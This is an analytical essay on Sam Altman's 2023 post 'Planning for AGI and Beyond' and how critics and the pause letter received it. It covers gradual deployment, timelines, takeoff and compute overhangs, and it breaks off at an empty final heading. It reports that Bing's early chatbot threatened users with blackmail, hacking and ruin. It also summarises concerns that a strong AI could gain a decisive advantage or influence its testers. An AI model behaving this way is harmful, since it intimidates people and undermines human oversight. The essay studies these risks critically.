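# Sam Altman's "Planning for AGI and Beyond" (2023) and How It Was Received

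## OpenAI in February 2023 and what the post said

*Planning for AGI and Beyond* is an OpenAI blog post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained how the company meant to build AI systems smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. Altman published it on 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The post is short and contains no technical results. One part is an argument about strategy, and the rest is mostly a list of things OpenAI already did, intended to do, or thought somebody ought to do.

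### The company behind the post

OpenAI had been making promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI) for years. Its 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI thought that policy work and safety advocacy alone would give it too little influence. These two commitments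 are in tension, and the same tension appears throughout the 2023 post.

Staying at the cutting edge of AI cost more than a nonprofit could raise. When OpenAI (2019) announced a new "capped-profit" company, it expected to spend billions of dollars on staff and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the first round. Anything above the cap would go to the original nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. At the time, OpenAI still believed it could do the most good by working on new technology rather than commercial products.

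By the winter of 2022–23, OpenAI was firmly in the product business. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and described the launch as the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems. In January, OpenAI (2023) announced that Microsoft had agreed to invest billions more over several years, following its investments in 2019 and 2021. OpenAI added that it remained a capped-profit company under its nonprofit.

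Microsoft then put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, and in early February opened the new chatbot to a limited group of users. Problems appeared within days. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) reported that Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had published what appeared to be the chatbot's confidential instructions, asked what it knew about him. It called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". The chatbot told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Microsoft attributed the erratic answers largely to very long conversations and limited their length.

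Outsiders could only guess which model was producing these messages until March. On the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running an early version of it for five weeks, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4*. So when Altman wrote about releasing ever stronger models one step at a time, OpenAI had already trained the next model but not announced it, and members of the public were already talking to it through Microsoft's Bing.

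### The terms

Altman defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition includes no test for "generally smarter", so it is looser than the Charter's, which one could at least try to check against the labour market. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, and also the research on how to do so. Altman showed a draft of the post to Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about AI catastrophe. Soares (2023) later compared parts of the draft with the final text in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. The draft described aligned models as ones that "reliably follow their users' intentions". Altman cut that explanation, so the published post leaves open whose intentions count.

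The remaining terms concern speed. Timelines are estimates of when AGI will exist, and someone with short timelines expects it soon. Takeoff is the period between the first AGI and much more powerful successors. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts months or less. A compute overhang is computing power that already exists but that nobody is yet using for AI. If someone discovers a better method while the overhang is large, they can scale it up at once, and progress jumps.

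### The opening and the four combinations

The post begins with the benefits Altman expected from AGI: abundance, a faster-growing world economy, new scientific knowledge, and help for everyone with almost any mental task. He also named the risks of misuse, "drastic accidents" and disruption to society. Because the benefits were so large, he thought it was neither possible nor desirable to stop AGI's development "forever". "Forever" does not rule out a temporary halt, which he did not discuss at this point.

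In a footnote, Altman gives his reasons for some optimism. AGI would apparently take huge amounts of compute, so the world would know who was working on it. He now thought AGI was less likely to emerge, as researchers had once pictured, from software agents that competed with one another and evolved in ways people could hardly observe. Language models had also progressed further than almost anyone had predicted, and they could learn from humanity's preferences and writings.

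The same footnote contains the post's most disputed claim. AGI might come soon or late, and the takeoff might be slow or fast, which makes four combinations. Altman wrote that "many of us" at OpenAI thought the safest was short timelines with a slow takeoff, though he did not predict which combination would occur. He reasoned that an early AGI would make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang, and that a slow takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

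The post then states three principles. OpenAI wanted AGI to help humanity flourish as fully as possible. It wanted people to share widely and fairly in AGI's benefits, in access to it and in its governance. And it wanted to get through "massive risks" by releasing less powerful versions first and learning from them, to minimize situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. The draft that Soares saw said "avoid" instead of "minimize". "Minimize" is a more modest aim, because it leaves open the possibility that step-by-step release might not prevent every such situation.

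### The argument for gradual deployment

The main argument comes under the heading "The short term". Altman did not lay it out formally, but it can be put in five lines:

1. Theory is a poor guide to powerful AI. Things play out "more strangely than expected", and most expert predictions have been wrong.
2. Developers and society therefore have to learn from systems in actual use.
3. Mistakes cost less while the systems are weak.
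4. People, policymakers and institutions need time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulation.
5. So OpenAI should release successively stronger systems and learn from each, because a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one.

The case for public release rests partly on the claim that theory misleads, which few people would dispute. It also requires that important faults appear in public use but stay hidden in private testing, and that somebody acts when they appear. The Bing affair was a recent test of this. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer and one of the people who reviewed Altman's draft, had told a reporter that such problems were "impossible to discover in the lab". On the day the post appeared, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that a user in India, Deepa Gupta, had complained of much the same behaviour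 on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch. Fortune, which published the report, could not confirm that the messages were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing an earlier chatbot with the same codename, Sydney, in India since late 2020.

If Gupta's account is right, it partly supports Altman's case for deployment, because a trial with real users found the fault before the wider release. But Microsoft launched anyway, and the fault recurred and made the front page of the New York Times. Deployment produces complaints, but a company in a hurry may not learn from them.

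The argument also depends on lessons from weak systems carrying over to strong ones. If a model does no serious harm because it lacks the ability, its record is poor evidence about a successor that has the ability. Altman saw some of this difficulty, and wrote that more powerful models would require new alignment techniques and tests to show when current techniques were failing. But he gave no reason to expect that the strongest systems would fail in ways similar enough to their predecessors for practice with the earlier systems to prepare people for the later ones.

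Small mistakes also have to stay small once their indirect harms are counted. A rude chatbot does little damage, but releasing a successful one may do more if it pushes competitors to hurry. Time reported that since ChatGPT's success, large technology companies had been rushing out systems they had previously held back while they worked on making them safer. Altman named "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment, but he did not say how OpenAI would weigh that harm against what it learned.

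How much time gradual releases give society depends on how far apart they are. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, Bing's chatbot in early February 2023, and GPT-4 in mid-March. The public could notice within those fifteen weeks that something was happening, but a legislature would need far more time to regulate it.

The conclusion also has a gap, because Altman compared gradual release only with sudden release, not with slower development. Gradual release looks better than sudden release on almost any view. But a company could train models as fast as its money allowed, release them gradually, and still follow his argument.

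### How OpenAI's own plans had changed

Altman used OpenAI's history to show how badly planning "in a vacuum" works. In a second footnote, he recalled that the founders had not expected scaling, meaning the training of larger models with more data and compute, to matter as much as it did. When they realized it would be critical, they also realized that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, so they changed OpenAI's structure. They had also planned to release everything they made, an approach Altman now called wrong. OpenAI would instead look for safe ways to share access to its systems and their benefits, while still publishing some of its code and models. OpenAI had already signaled a move in this direction in its 2018 Charter, where it said that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published.

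These are fair examples of learning from experience. They also show that OpenAI had not kept to two of its founding plans, its legal form and its openness, because of its need for money and its view of the risks. A reader in 2023 had some reason to wonder whether OpenAI would keep its newer promises.

### The stated caution

Altman wrote that OpenAI was becoming "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models" as its models got closer to AGI. He expected its decisions to require much more caution than society usually applies to new technologies, and more than many users would like. He said that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious and that he would be delighted if they were right, "but we are going to operate as if these risks are existential", that is, as if humanity's survival or whole future were at stake.

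He also wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for instance because releases were empowering malicious actors, causing social and economic disruption or speeding up an unsafe race. He did not say how OpenAI would measure such a shift or name anyone outside the company who would judge it. The statement covers only releases, although he had just professed caution about creating models as well.

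### Alignment and control by users

The next part of the plan was to make models more aligned and steerable. Altman's example was the progress from the first GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. He wanted society to agree on very wide bounds for the use of AI and to leave individual users a lot of discretion within them. The default behaviour of OpenAI's products would be fairly constrained, but users could easily change it.

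Altman proposed using AI itself for the harder problem of supervising systems that people cannot easily check. In the shorter term, models would help humans evaluate the outputs of more complex models and monitor complex systems. Later, they would help devise better alignment techniques. He added that safety and capability often have to advance together, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. This supports staying at the frontier, as the Charter demanded, but it also suits the interests of a company already there. Altman did not identify the safety work he had in mind.

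### The commitments

Altman called for a global conversation on how to govern AI, distribute its benefits and share access to it, then turned to OpenAI's structure and to outside checks. Some of his statements are worded much more strongly than others. The table includes his statement on the balance between safety and capability, which comes slightly earlier in the post.

| Commitment | Standing in the post | What Altman left open |
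|---|---|---|
| Assist other organizations in late-stage AGI development instead of racing them | Present practice (Charter clause) | Which organizations qualify |
| Cap on shareholders' returns | Present practice | The size of the cap |
| Control by a nonprofit that can override profit interests | Present practice | When it would use the power |
| Independent audits before release | Intention, with more detail promised for later in 2023 | Who audits, and what follows from a bad result |
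| Public standards for stopping a training run, releasing a model or withdrawing it | Intention | Who sets and enforces them |
| Insight for major governments into large training runs | Intention | What counts as large |
| Safety progress gaining on capability progress | Intention | How to measure either |
| Independent review before training begins | "At some point" | When, and by whom |
| Agreed limit on the growth of compute for new models | "At some point", for the most advanced efforts | The limit, and who must agree |

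The measures already in place all concerned OpenAI's structure and governance. Altman described strong powers for the nonprofit, which could cancel OpenAI's obligations to shareholders if safety required it, or pay for a very large experiment in universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The checks on the models themselves were all still to come. Some were closer to opinions about what AI developers and governments should do than to intentions, since Altman mostly wrote that "we think it's important" for them to happen. He wrote only that "it may be important" to have review before training and to limit compute growth. The sentence about safety gaining on capability was a late addition and does not appear in the passage of the draft that Soares reproduced.

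The post also stated the Charter clause somewhat more weakly than the original. In 2018 OpenAI had promised to stop competing and had suggested a condition that would trigger the promise. Altman's summary mentioned assisting other organizations "to advance safety instead of racing with them", but left out the trigger. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had since given up the promise to step aside. In October 2025 OpenAI added a notice to the post saying that the post's description of the company's structure was out of date.

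The Decoder's news story at the time, *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*, instead took its headline from the post's request that governments have insight into AI training. That request would have applied to OpenAI's competitors as much as to OpenAI.

### The long term and the reviewers

The last part of the post discusses what comes after the first AGI, which Altman called "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". He thought progress would probably continue, perhaps for a long time at the pace of the previous decade. He warned that a misaligned superintelligence, or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, could do grievous harm to the world. He asked for great scrutiny of every attempt to build AGI and for public consultation on major decisions.

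Altman singled out AI that can speed up science, especially AGI that can speed up its own development. Even if the transition started slowly, he expected it "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". This fits awkwardly with the case for gradual deployment, because learning from each release takes time, and his forecast implied that there would be least time when the systems were most dangerous. He thought the leading AGI efforts would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", if only to let society adapt. He did not say how competitors would recognize such a juncture or agree on it.

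Altman thanked ten outside readers by name, as well as the OpenAI team. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker concerned with AI risk, had been on the board in 2019. Kevin Scott and Brad Smith were senior executives at Microsoft. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, had both worked at OpenAI. The others were Soares, Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Google's laboratory DeepMind, and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb. These readers held a wide range of opinions, and being thanked did not imply support for the post. Soares called his disagreements with Altman "pretty major".

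## The first responses, February to April 2023

The most detailed early replies to Altman came from people who, like him, thought AGI might end in catastrophe. They were glad the head of OpenAI had admitted this in public, but they complained that his company was bringing the danger closer while promising to be careful when it arrived. Another group of critics thought AGI was mostly hype.

### The charge of using up time

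On 1 March Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers among people concerned about AI risk, published *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) there. He asked readers to imagine that ExxonMobil calls preventing climate change its core value, has consulted the leading environmentalists, and promises to do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might feel flattered at first, and then wonder whether there is any single moment when the threat becomes real, whether the company means to keep pumping oil until then, and whether that moment has already passed. Even an honest oil company would be tempted to keep waiting for better proof.

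Alexander found the promise more believable from OpenAI than from an oil company. Every extra half degree of warming does damage, but AI may do little harm until some later system crosses a threshold, so moving fast now and carefully later is not absurd. He objected that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because each advance in capabilities shortens the time alignment researchers have to learn how to control superintelligence before it arrives. He cited Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. In 2022 its forecast for superintelligence was about 2043, which would have given researchers twenty years. By the time he wrote, it was 2031, which left eight.

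The Metaculus figures illustrate the charge but don't prove it. Alexander himself suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. A forecast can also move because people discover that AI was closer than they had thought, in which case researchers had less time than they believed but didn't lose any. OpenAI is to blame only for the part of the shift it caused, through its own research and by attracting money and rivals to the field, and the figures can't separate that part from the rest.

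Altman argued that gradual releases give society time to adjust. Alexander replied that a company which really wanted this would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT, with GPT-4 soon to follow. He thought OpenAI was gradualist only in that it didn't do all its research in secret and release everything at once. Alexander's standard is too strict if taken literally, since society has arguably not fully adapted to social media yet. But any wait long enough to matter would have slowed OpenAI a great deal.

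### The case for speed

Alexander then tried to work out why intelligent people at OpenAI might still think moving fast was safer. He had not asked them but pieced together three arguments from debates he had heard.

The race argument starts from the claim that alignment research is more useful when the AI under study is more advanced. Today's researchers can study how to stop a chatbot from using bad words, but they can't study how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons, because no such system exists. Suppose the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones. They can give up that lead only once, by slowing down until the others catch up. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years with chatbots, while slowing down just before dangerous systems appear would give them two more years with systems close to the dangerous ones. On this argument, the careful developers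 should keep going at full speed for now to protect their lead.

According to the compute argument, people should want as much time as possible between an AI somewhat smarter than they are and one vastly smarter, which Alexander represented as IQ 200 and IQ 1000. People could probably cope with the first and learn from it, and it might even help with alignment. If researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, further progress will depend mainly on building bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers can't quickly raise $1 billion for the next ones. If researchers don't find the easy improvements, the first moderately superhuman AI might find them itself and improve very quickly on hardware it already has.

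The fire alarm argument is about politics. People laughed when Bing's chatbot threatened its users, but a stronger system may one day do something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone, and governments and scientists may then respond seriously. They would have a better chance of succeeding if this happened five years before the most dangerous systems arrived rather than five months before. Fast progress now might lengthen that interval, for the reasons given in the other two arguments.

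All three arguments are for giving up time now to gain time later. This is worthwhile only if the later time materializes, it is worth the larger amount given up, and everyone involved behaves well when it comes. In the discussion thread *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, a commenter quoted a calculation that if losing one year now gains half a year later, a later year must be worth twice as much as a year now to break even.

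Alexander doubted every condition. OpenAI had seemed to take the lead with its GPT language models, but within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. After OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E, little-known startups soon matched it with Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. He also questioned whether extra time would be more valuable later, since the alignment researchers he had talked to were already busy with existing models and wanted to understand those before the next generation came out. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. The last condition required companies to use a hard-won lead for safety work when they could use it to sell products, and it required governments to handle a crisis sensibly.

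Alexander's evidence is strongest against the race argument, which fails if nobody can hold a lead. It is much weaker against the compute argument, which depends on the whole field using up the easy improvements, whichever company finds them. That argument can still hold if rivals catch up with OpenAI within months. It would be weaker if there were so many undiscovered improvements that the field couldn't exhaust them in the 2020s, however fast it worked, but neither Alexander nor Altman had evidence on that point.

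### Only one chance with a strong system

Nate Soares made a more basic objection. In his comments on the draft, he wrote that releasing weaker systems would not help in the situations he expected, where humanity has only one chance to get things right. He predicted sharp changes that had little to do with how OpenAI timed its releases, and he guessed that an early AGI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If he was right, people could practise on many chatbots and still be unable to recover from a mistake with the first dangerous system. He did not argue for this forecast in his comments, but he wanted it on record that some people held it and that continuous deployment did not address their concern.

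In *AI #2* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described how this failure might happen. Developers would choose safety methods because they worked on weak systems, but those methods would probably stop working on much stronger ones. The developers might not notice at first that a new release was strong enough for the methods to fail, and that release would have been their one chance to get safety right. He did not think ChatGPT or GPT-4 was about to reach that point, but he worried that a company whose habits and income depended on frequent releases would find it very hard to stop when it needed to.

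The same reasoning made Mowshowitz doubt the value of audits just before release. If training had already produced a dangerous AGI, testing it would give it a way to influence the testers, and he thought it would probably be too late by then. A review before training could still prevent the system from being created, but Altman had treated the audit before release as more urgent.

A LessWrong commenter partly defended Altman. The commenter thought that if humanity is in danger because it can't learn by trial and error as usual, it is reasonable to look for a way to make that possible, since the alternative is to work everything out from first principles. Several others in the thread knew the argument for a sudden jump in AI's abilities and found it implausible. Soares's objection depends heavily on that jump, because if each system is only somewhat more capable than the one before, the lessons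 from one release have a fair chance of applying to the next.

Even so, a company can learn from existing systems without releasing stronger ones. Soares pointed out that developers could also do interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. He thought that if capabilities stopped advancing that day, alignment researchers would have many years of catching up to do. Alexander had heard much the same from researchers.

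### Kind words and a faster race

None of these critics dismissed the post. Soares wrote "hooray" next to the promise to treat the risks as existential, and he praised the Charter clause on assisting other projects and the cap on investors' returns. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised and said the post had made him think somewhat better of OpenAI. On LessWrong, one reader commended Altman for a clear account of his worldview. Another called the post "cheap words" in some sense, but thought it much better for a company's leaders to have acknowledged existential risk openly. A few readers were less impressed, and one found the text so careful to avoid controversy that it inspired no confidence.

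Comparing the draft with the published post gives some idea of how much the criticism achieved. Apart from the changes described earlier, "amplifier of human will", a description of AGI that Soares had qualms about, became "amplifier of humanity". Soares found the sentence about changing plans too vague, and Altman added "around continuous deployment". Altman also deleted a sentence referring to OpenAI's published approach to alignment research. Soares had said that approach basically wouldn't work unless the early systems were already very well aligned, but the post still proposes using AI to find better alignment techniques. Nine other named readers and the OpenAI team also reviewed drafts, so nobody can attribute any particular edit to Soares. His impression was that Altman had accommodated other people's views in the wording without changing his mind on the important disagreements.

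Soares later added blunter comments because he feared his praise had made the disagreements look small. He wrote that OpenAI did not seem on track to live up to the post's admirable phrases, and was on track to get everyone killed. He hoped that endorsing the ideas in public would help them take hold inside the company, but added that "the actions are what ultimately matter, not the words".

Critics judged those actions mainly by ChatGPT. The LessWrong reader who had called the post cheap words thought that its release had greatly intensified the race between companies. This bears directly on Altman's claim that short timelines make coordination easier. They can do so only if the leading companies are trying to coordinate, and in this reader's view the release had shortened timelines and made coordination worse. The reader suspected Altman of having found a justification afterwards for something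 he wanted to do anyway. (The thread also contains a long exchange about the meaning of "compute overhang".)

There was some evidence for the charge. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to Akash's link to Alexander's essay, reported that Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University, had just urged China to commit fully to reaching AGI before the United States. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was recruiting researchers for a rival company. In the same week, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside developers at a price 90% lower than before. But a LessWrong commenter pointed out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 described delaying that model's release to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI had apparently shown some restraint over GPT-4, but the price cut seems unlikely to have slowed anyone down.

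Alexander considered the possibility that OpenAI was an ordinary company issuing pleasant statements for the usual reasons. He had in mind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed the previous November, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had talked a great deal about doing good. Alexander wished he had learned to be more careful about likeable founders with good intentions and aggressive companies. FTX's collapse is a reason to check what a company does, but it is not evidence about OpenAI's honesty in particular.

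Alexander still decided to accept the commitments, thank OpenAI for them and try to hold it to them. He thought public opinion could enforce some of them and courts perhaps others. He also wanted them to be more precise, because OpenAI had promised in its Charter to step aside but had not specified who would estimate another project's chance of success, what would count as AGI, or who would decide whether a project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". He asked OpenAI to publish the exact conditions that would trigger its promises and what it would do when they were met, so that nobody could change them later. He compared this to ExxonMobil legally binding itself to change course when warming passes 1.5 degrees. Near the end of the essay he left himself a reminder, dated 1 March 2024, to check whether anything had come of it.

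### Critics who rejected the premise

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejected the idea that OpenAI was building AGI. "Your system isn't AGI, it isn't a step towards AGI," she wrote in a Twitter thread that Futurism (2023) reported. She accused Altman of a sleight of hand because the post begins with what might happen if somebody creates AGI, then immediately discusses the potential AGI "has", as if it already existed. She also objected to OpenAI's belief that it was in a position to decide what benefits all of humanity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, called AGI a "sci-fi marketing ploy" and said that AI would improve steadily without any magic moment when it became AGI.

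Others agreed. VentureBeat (2023) quoted Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, who saw "delusions of grandeur" at OpenAI. It also quoted Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, who compared the authors to a cult with a machine god. VentureBeat's writer added that there was no agreed definition of AGI and no way to tell when it had arrived. Bashir (2023), in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, was milder. He found recent progress impressive but thought language models still had fundamental limitations, and he suggested that people drop the term AGI and say what they mean.

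Bender and Alexander both distrusted OpenAI, but they disagreed about what the company was doing wrong. Alexander took Altman's forecast seriously and complained that he wasn't acting on it. Bender thought the forecast was part of the problem because it made an ordinary company look like the guardian of humanity's future and distracted people from the harm its products were already doing. She listed damage to privacy, theft of creative work, pollution of the information people rely on, and the spread of biases. Their complaints call for different remedies, since slower training and precise triggers for stepping aside would do little for an artist whose work a company has already used, and rules on privacy and creative work would not stop a laboratory from building a system it couldn't control.

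Alexander's and Giansiracusa's responses overlapped on one point, OpenAI's motives. Alexander quoted Brian Chau, who suspected that OpenAI warned about its own products because the warnings made them sound exciting. Giansiracusa expressed nearly the same suspicion in the remark about marketing. That may have been OpenAI's motive, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are correct.

Later progress counts heavily against the sceptics' technical claims. Futurism wrote that language models had a very long way to go before they could compete with human intellect. By December 2026 the successors of those models were solving mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If AGI means anything close to what Altman said it meant, Bender was wrong to say that GPT was not even a step towards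 it.

But despite this progress, AGI still has no agreed definition, and Giansiracusa's prediction that there would be no magic moment still looks reasonable. Progress also cannot settle who should decide what benefits humanity. Bender's complaints about privacy and creative work apply at least as much to a capable model as to a weak one. She has not changed her mind about her other criticisms, and in April 2025, on the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and Hanna (2025) were still attacking the idea that AGI is inevitable.

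### "That point is now"

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It quoted Altman's statement that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training and to limit the growth of compute, and added, "We agree. That point is now." The letter called on all laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024).

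The quotation was effective because Altman had given no date, so anybody could propose one. But the letter's "we agree" overstated the agreement. Altman had written only that these steps "may be important", and a limit on how fast compute grows is much milder than the halt the letter demanded, which he had never endorsed.

Altman responded at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April. Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reported that he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust and said that safety standards had to rise as capabilities became more serious. After training GPT-4, he added, OpenAI had held it back for more than six months to study its safety and reduce the risks. But he thought the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training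 GPT-5 AI model* (2023). An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and he said it was not and would not be for some time. He also said that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised important safety issues, which the letter had left out.

The last point was a good one, because OpenAI had announced plugins a few weeks earlier that let GPT-4 take actions on a user's behalf, and a pause only on training larger models would not stop a company from adding tools to an existing one. The six-month delay was a weaker reply, because the letter asked laboratories to stop training and Altman answered with how long OpenAI had waited before a release. Bing's users had also had an early version of GPT-4 before its official launch.

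If, as Altman said, OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 for some time, a six-month pause might have made little difference to the company. But OpenAI was free to change its plans, so rivals couldn't rely on them, which is why the letter called for a public and verifiable pause. SiliconANGLE noted that Altman had not said OpenAI was pausing work on its other models.

Bill Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called a pause impractical and nearly impossible to enforce without governments, Business Insider reported. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, said that Musk, who had signed the letter, and others wanted the pause so they could catch up. Business Insider reported that same week that Musk had bought thousands of graphics processors for his own AI project.

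At the event, Altman also repeated the main argument of his post. He said releasing "deeply imperfect" systems was worth it because people could experience them and understand their benefits and drawbacks, even though OpenAI tended to embarrass itself in public and often had to change its mind. In these reports, seven weeks after the post, he still gave no date for independent review before training.

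## The dispute over short timelines and a slow takeoff, 2023 to 2026

Altman's footnote explained his preference for short timelines and a slow takeoff in only one sentence. In mid-2023 Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz, who did not work at OpenAI and were not in touch with its leaders, tried to write out the whole argument on LessWrong in a form Altman could recognize as his own. Neither fully accepted it, but they found it stronger than they had expected, and they thought OpenAI was likely to act on it whether or not it was right.

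### The argument in full

Hadshar and Lintz began by conceding that the best outcome would be for AGI to arrive late and takeoff to be slow, because people would have more time before takeoff and just as much during it. They argued only that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, and that the extra time during takeoff could be worth the time lost before it.

Like Altman, Hadshar and Lintz thought a slow takeoff was safer because it leaves more time for precautions. They also wanted it to be continuous, since a takeoff that lasts for years could still include a sudden leap that overwhelms every precaution. Continuity matters especially if developers use each generation of AI to help align the next, such as GPT-5 to align GPT-6, because this works only if the gap between generations is small. A drawback of a slow takeoff is that it gives more companies and countries time to build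 powerful models. Hadshar and Lintz expected this to be less of a problem if AGI came soon, while a few Western companies still led the field.

Hadshar and Lintz gave two reasons why an early AGI would make a slow takeoff more likely. The first was that laboratories could coordinate more easily in 2023, when there were only a handful of leading ones, most of them acknowledged the risk, and their need for compute made them easy to identify. Later there might be more laboratories, some of them Chinese and some less cautious, and they would find it harder to agree to slow down. The second was that the compute overhang was plausibly small in 2023 and might grow if chip technology improved suddenly or investors put in much more money. A ban on large training runs could also enlarge it, because the world would go on making chips during the ban.

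Like Alexander's arguments for speed, this one works only if a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. Hadshar and Lintz argued that it would be, for regulation and public adaptation as well as for safety research. Paul Christiano, who reviewed Altman's draft, thought most safety work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe would be. But he also thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. He wished the world had reached GPT-3 in 2010, so that researchers could have used up the easy improvements earlier. So someone can value later time very highly without wanting companies to speed up now.

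Hadshar and Lintz were least sure whether even the safest path was safe enough. They suggested that the leading companies might slow down once a test revealed dangerous abilities, and that fairly narrow AI assistants might solve alignment before anyone built something more dangerous. A commenter doubted that people could check the assistants' work once AI was smarter than humans.

### A worked example

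Suppose, for illustration, that a much more powerful successor needs 100 times the compute of the first AGI, and that the compute companies use for AI triples every year. If there is no spare compute when AGI arrives, takeoff lasts log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. If companies can immediately use 30 times the compute the first AGI needed, they only have to increase that by a further factor of 3.3, which takes about 1.1 years.

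| Invented case | AGI arrives | Compute available at once | Length of takeoff | Successor arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no overhang | Year 8 | 1 times what AGI needed | 4.2 years | Year 12.2 |
| Late, large overhang | Year 14 | 30 times | 1.1 years | Year 15.1 |
| Early, large overhang | Year 8 | 30 times | 1.1 years | Year 9.1 |

An early AGI without an overhang gives people 3.1 more years of takeoff than the late case, but 6 fewer years before takeoff starts. They benefit only if a year of takeoff is worth about twice as much as an earlier year, which it easily would be by Christiano's estimate of the value of safety work. But if the early AGI also leaves 30 times as much compute available, takeoff is as short as in the late case, so people lose 6 years without getting a longer takeoff.

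Within days of Altman's post, a LessWrong commenter asked how short timelines could mean less of a compute overhang. In February 2023 companies could still spend far more on compute than they were spending, so an AGI built very soon would arrive long before they reached the limit.

Another commenter replied that if everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, computers would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop, whereas an AGI built in 2023 would need a huge and noticeable amount of compute. The first commenter accepted the reasoning but found Altman's wording confusing. AGI might take ten years because researchers work on it all that time, or because they stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. The world builds up a decade's worth of unused computing capacity only in the second case. The reply supports steady work over a long pause, but it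 doesn't show that the work should go as fast as possible.

The same commenter suggested that by "overhang" Altman might instead have meant the gap between the compute the first AGI needs with clumsy algorithms and the smaller amount it would need with better ones. The commenter thought short timelines clearly made this gap smaller. But short timelines seem at least as likely to widen it, because people who build AGI early have had less time to improve their algorithms, which leaves more for the AGI to improve. Alexander's version of the compute argument avoids this problem only if researchers find the easy improvements before AGI arrives.

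### Who controls the speed

Another objection, in the comments on Hadshar and Lintz's post, was that a company can't just choose a slow takeoff. It can bring AGI sooner by spending more, but the speed of takeoff afterwards depends mostly on the technology. In the example, OpenAI might be able to move AGI from year 14 to year 8, but it can't control how much compute the successor needs. If the successor needs only twice as much as the first AGI, takeoff lasts less than eight months even without an overhang. One of the two authors agreed that companies probably have more direct control over timelines than over takeoff.

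The thread also contained a defence of acceleration as a gamble between two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and acceleration might reduce humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, the chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% with restraint. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that acceleration makes survival ten times as likely in the easier world, which the two sides dispute.

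### The chip plan

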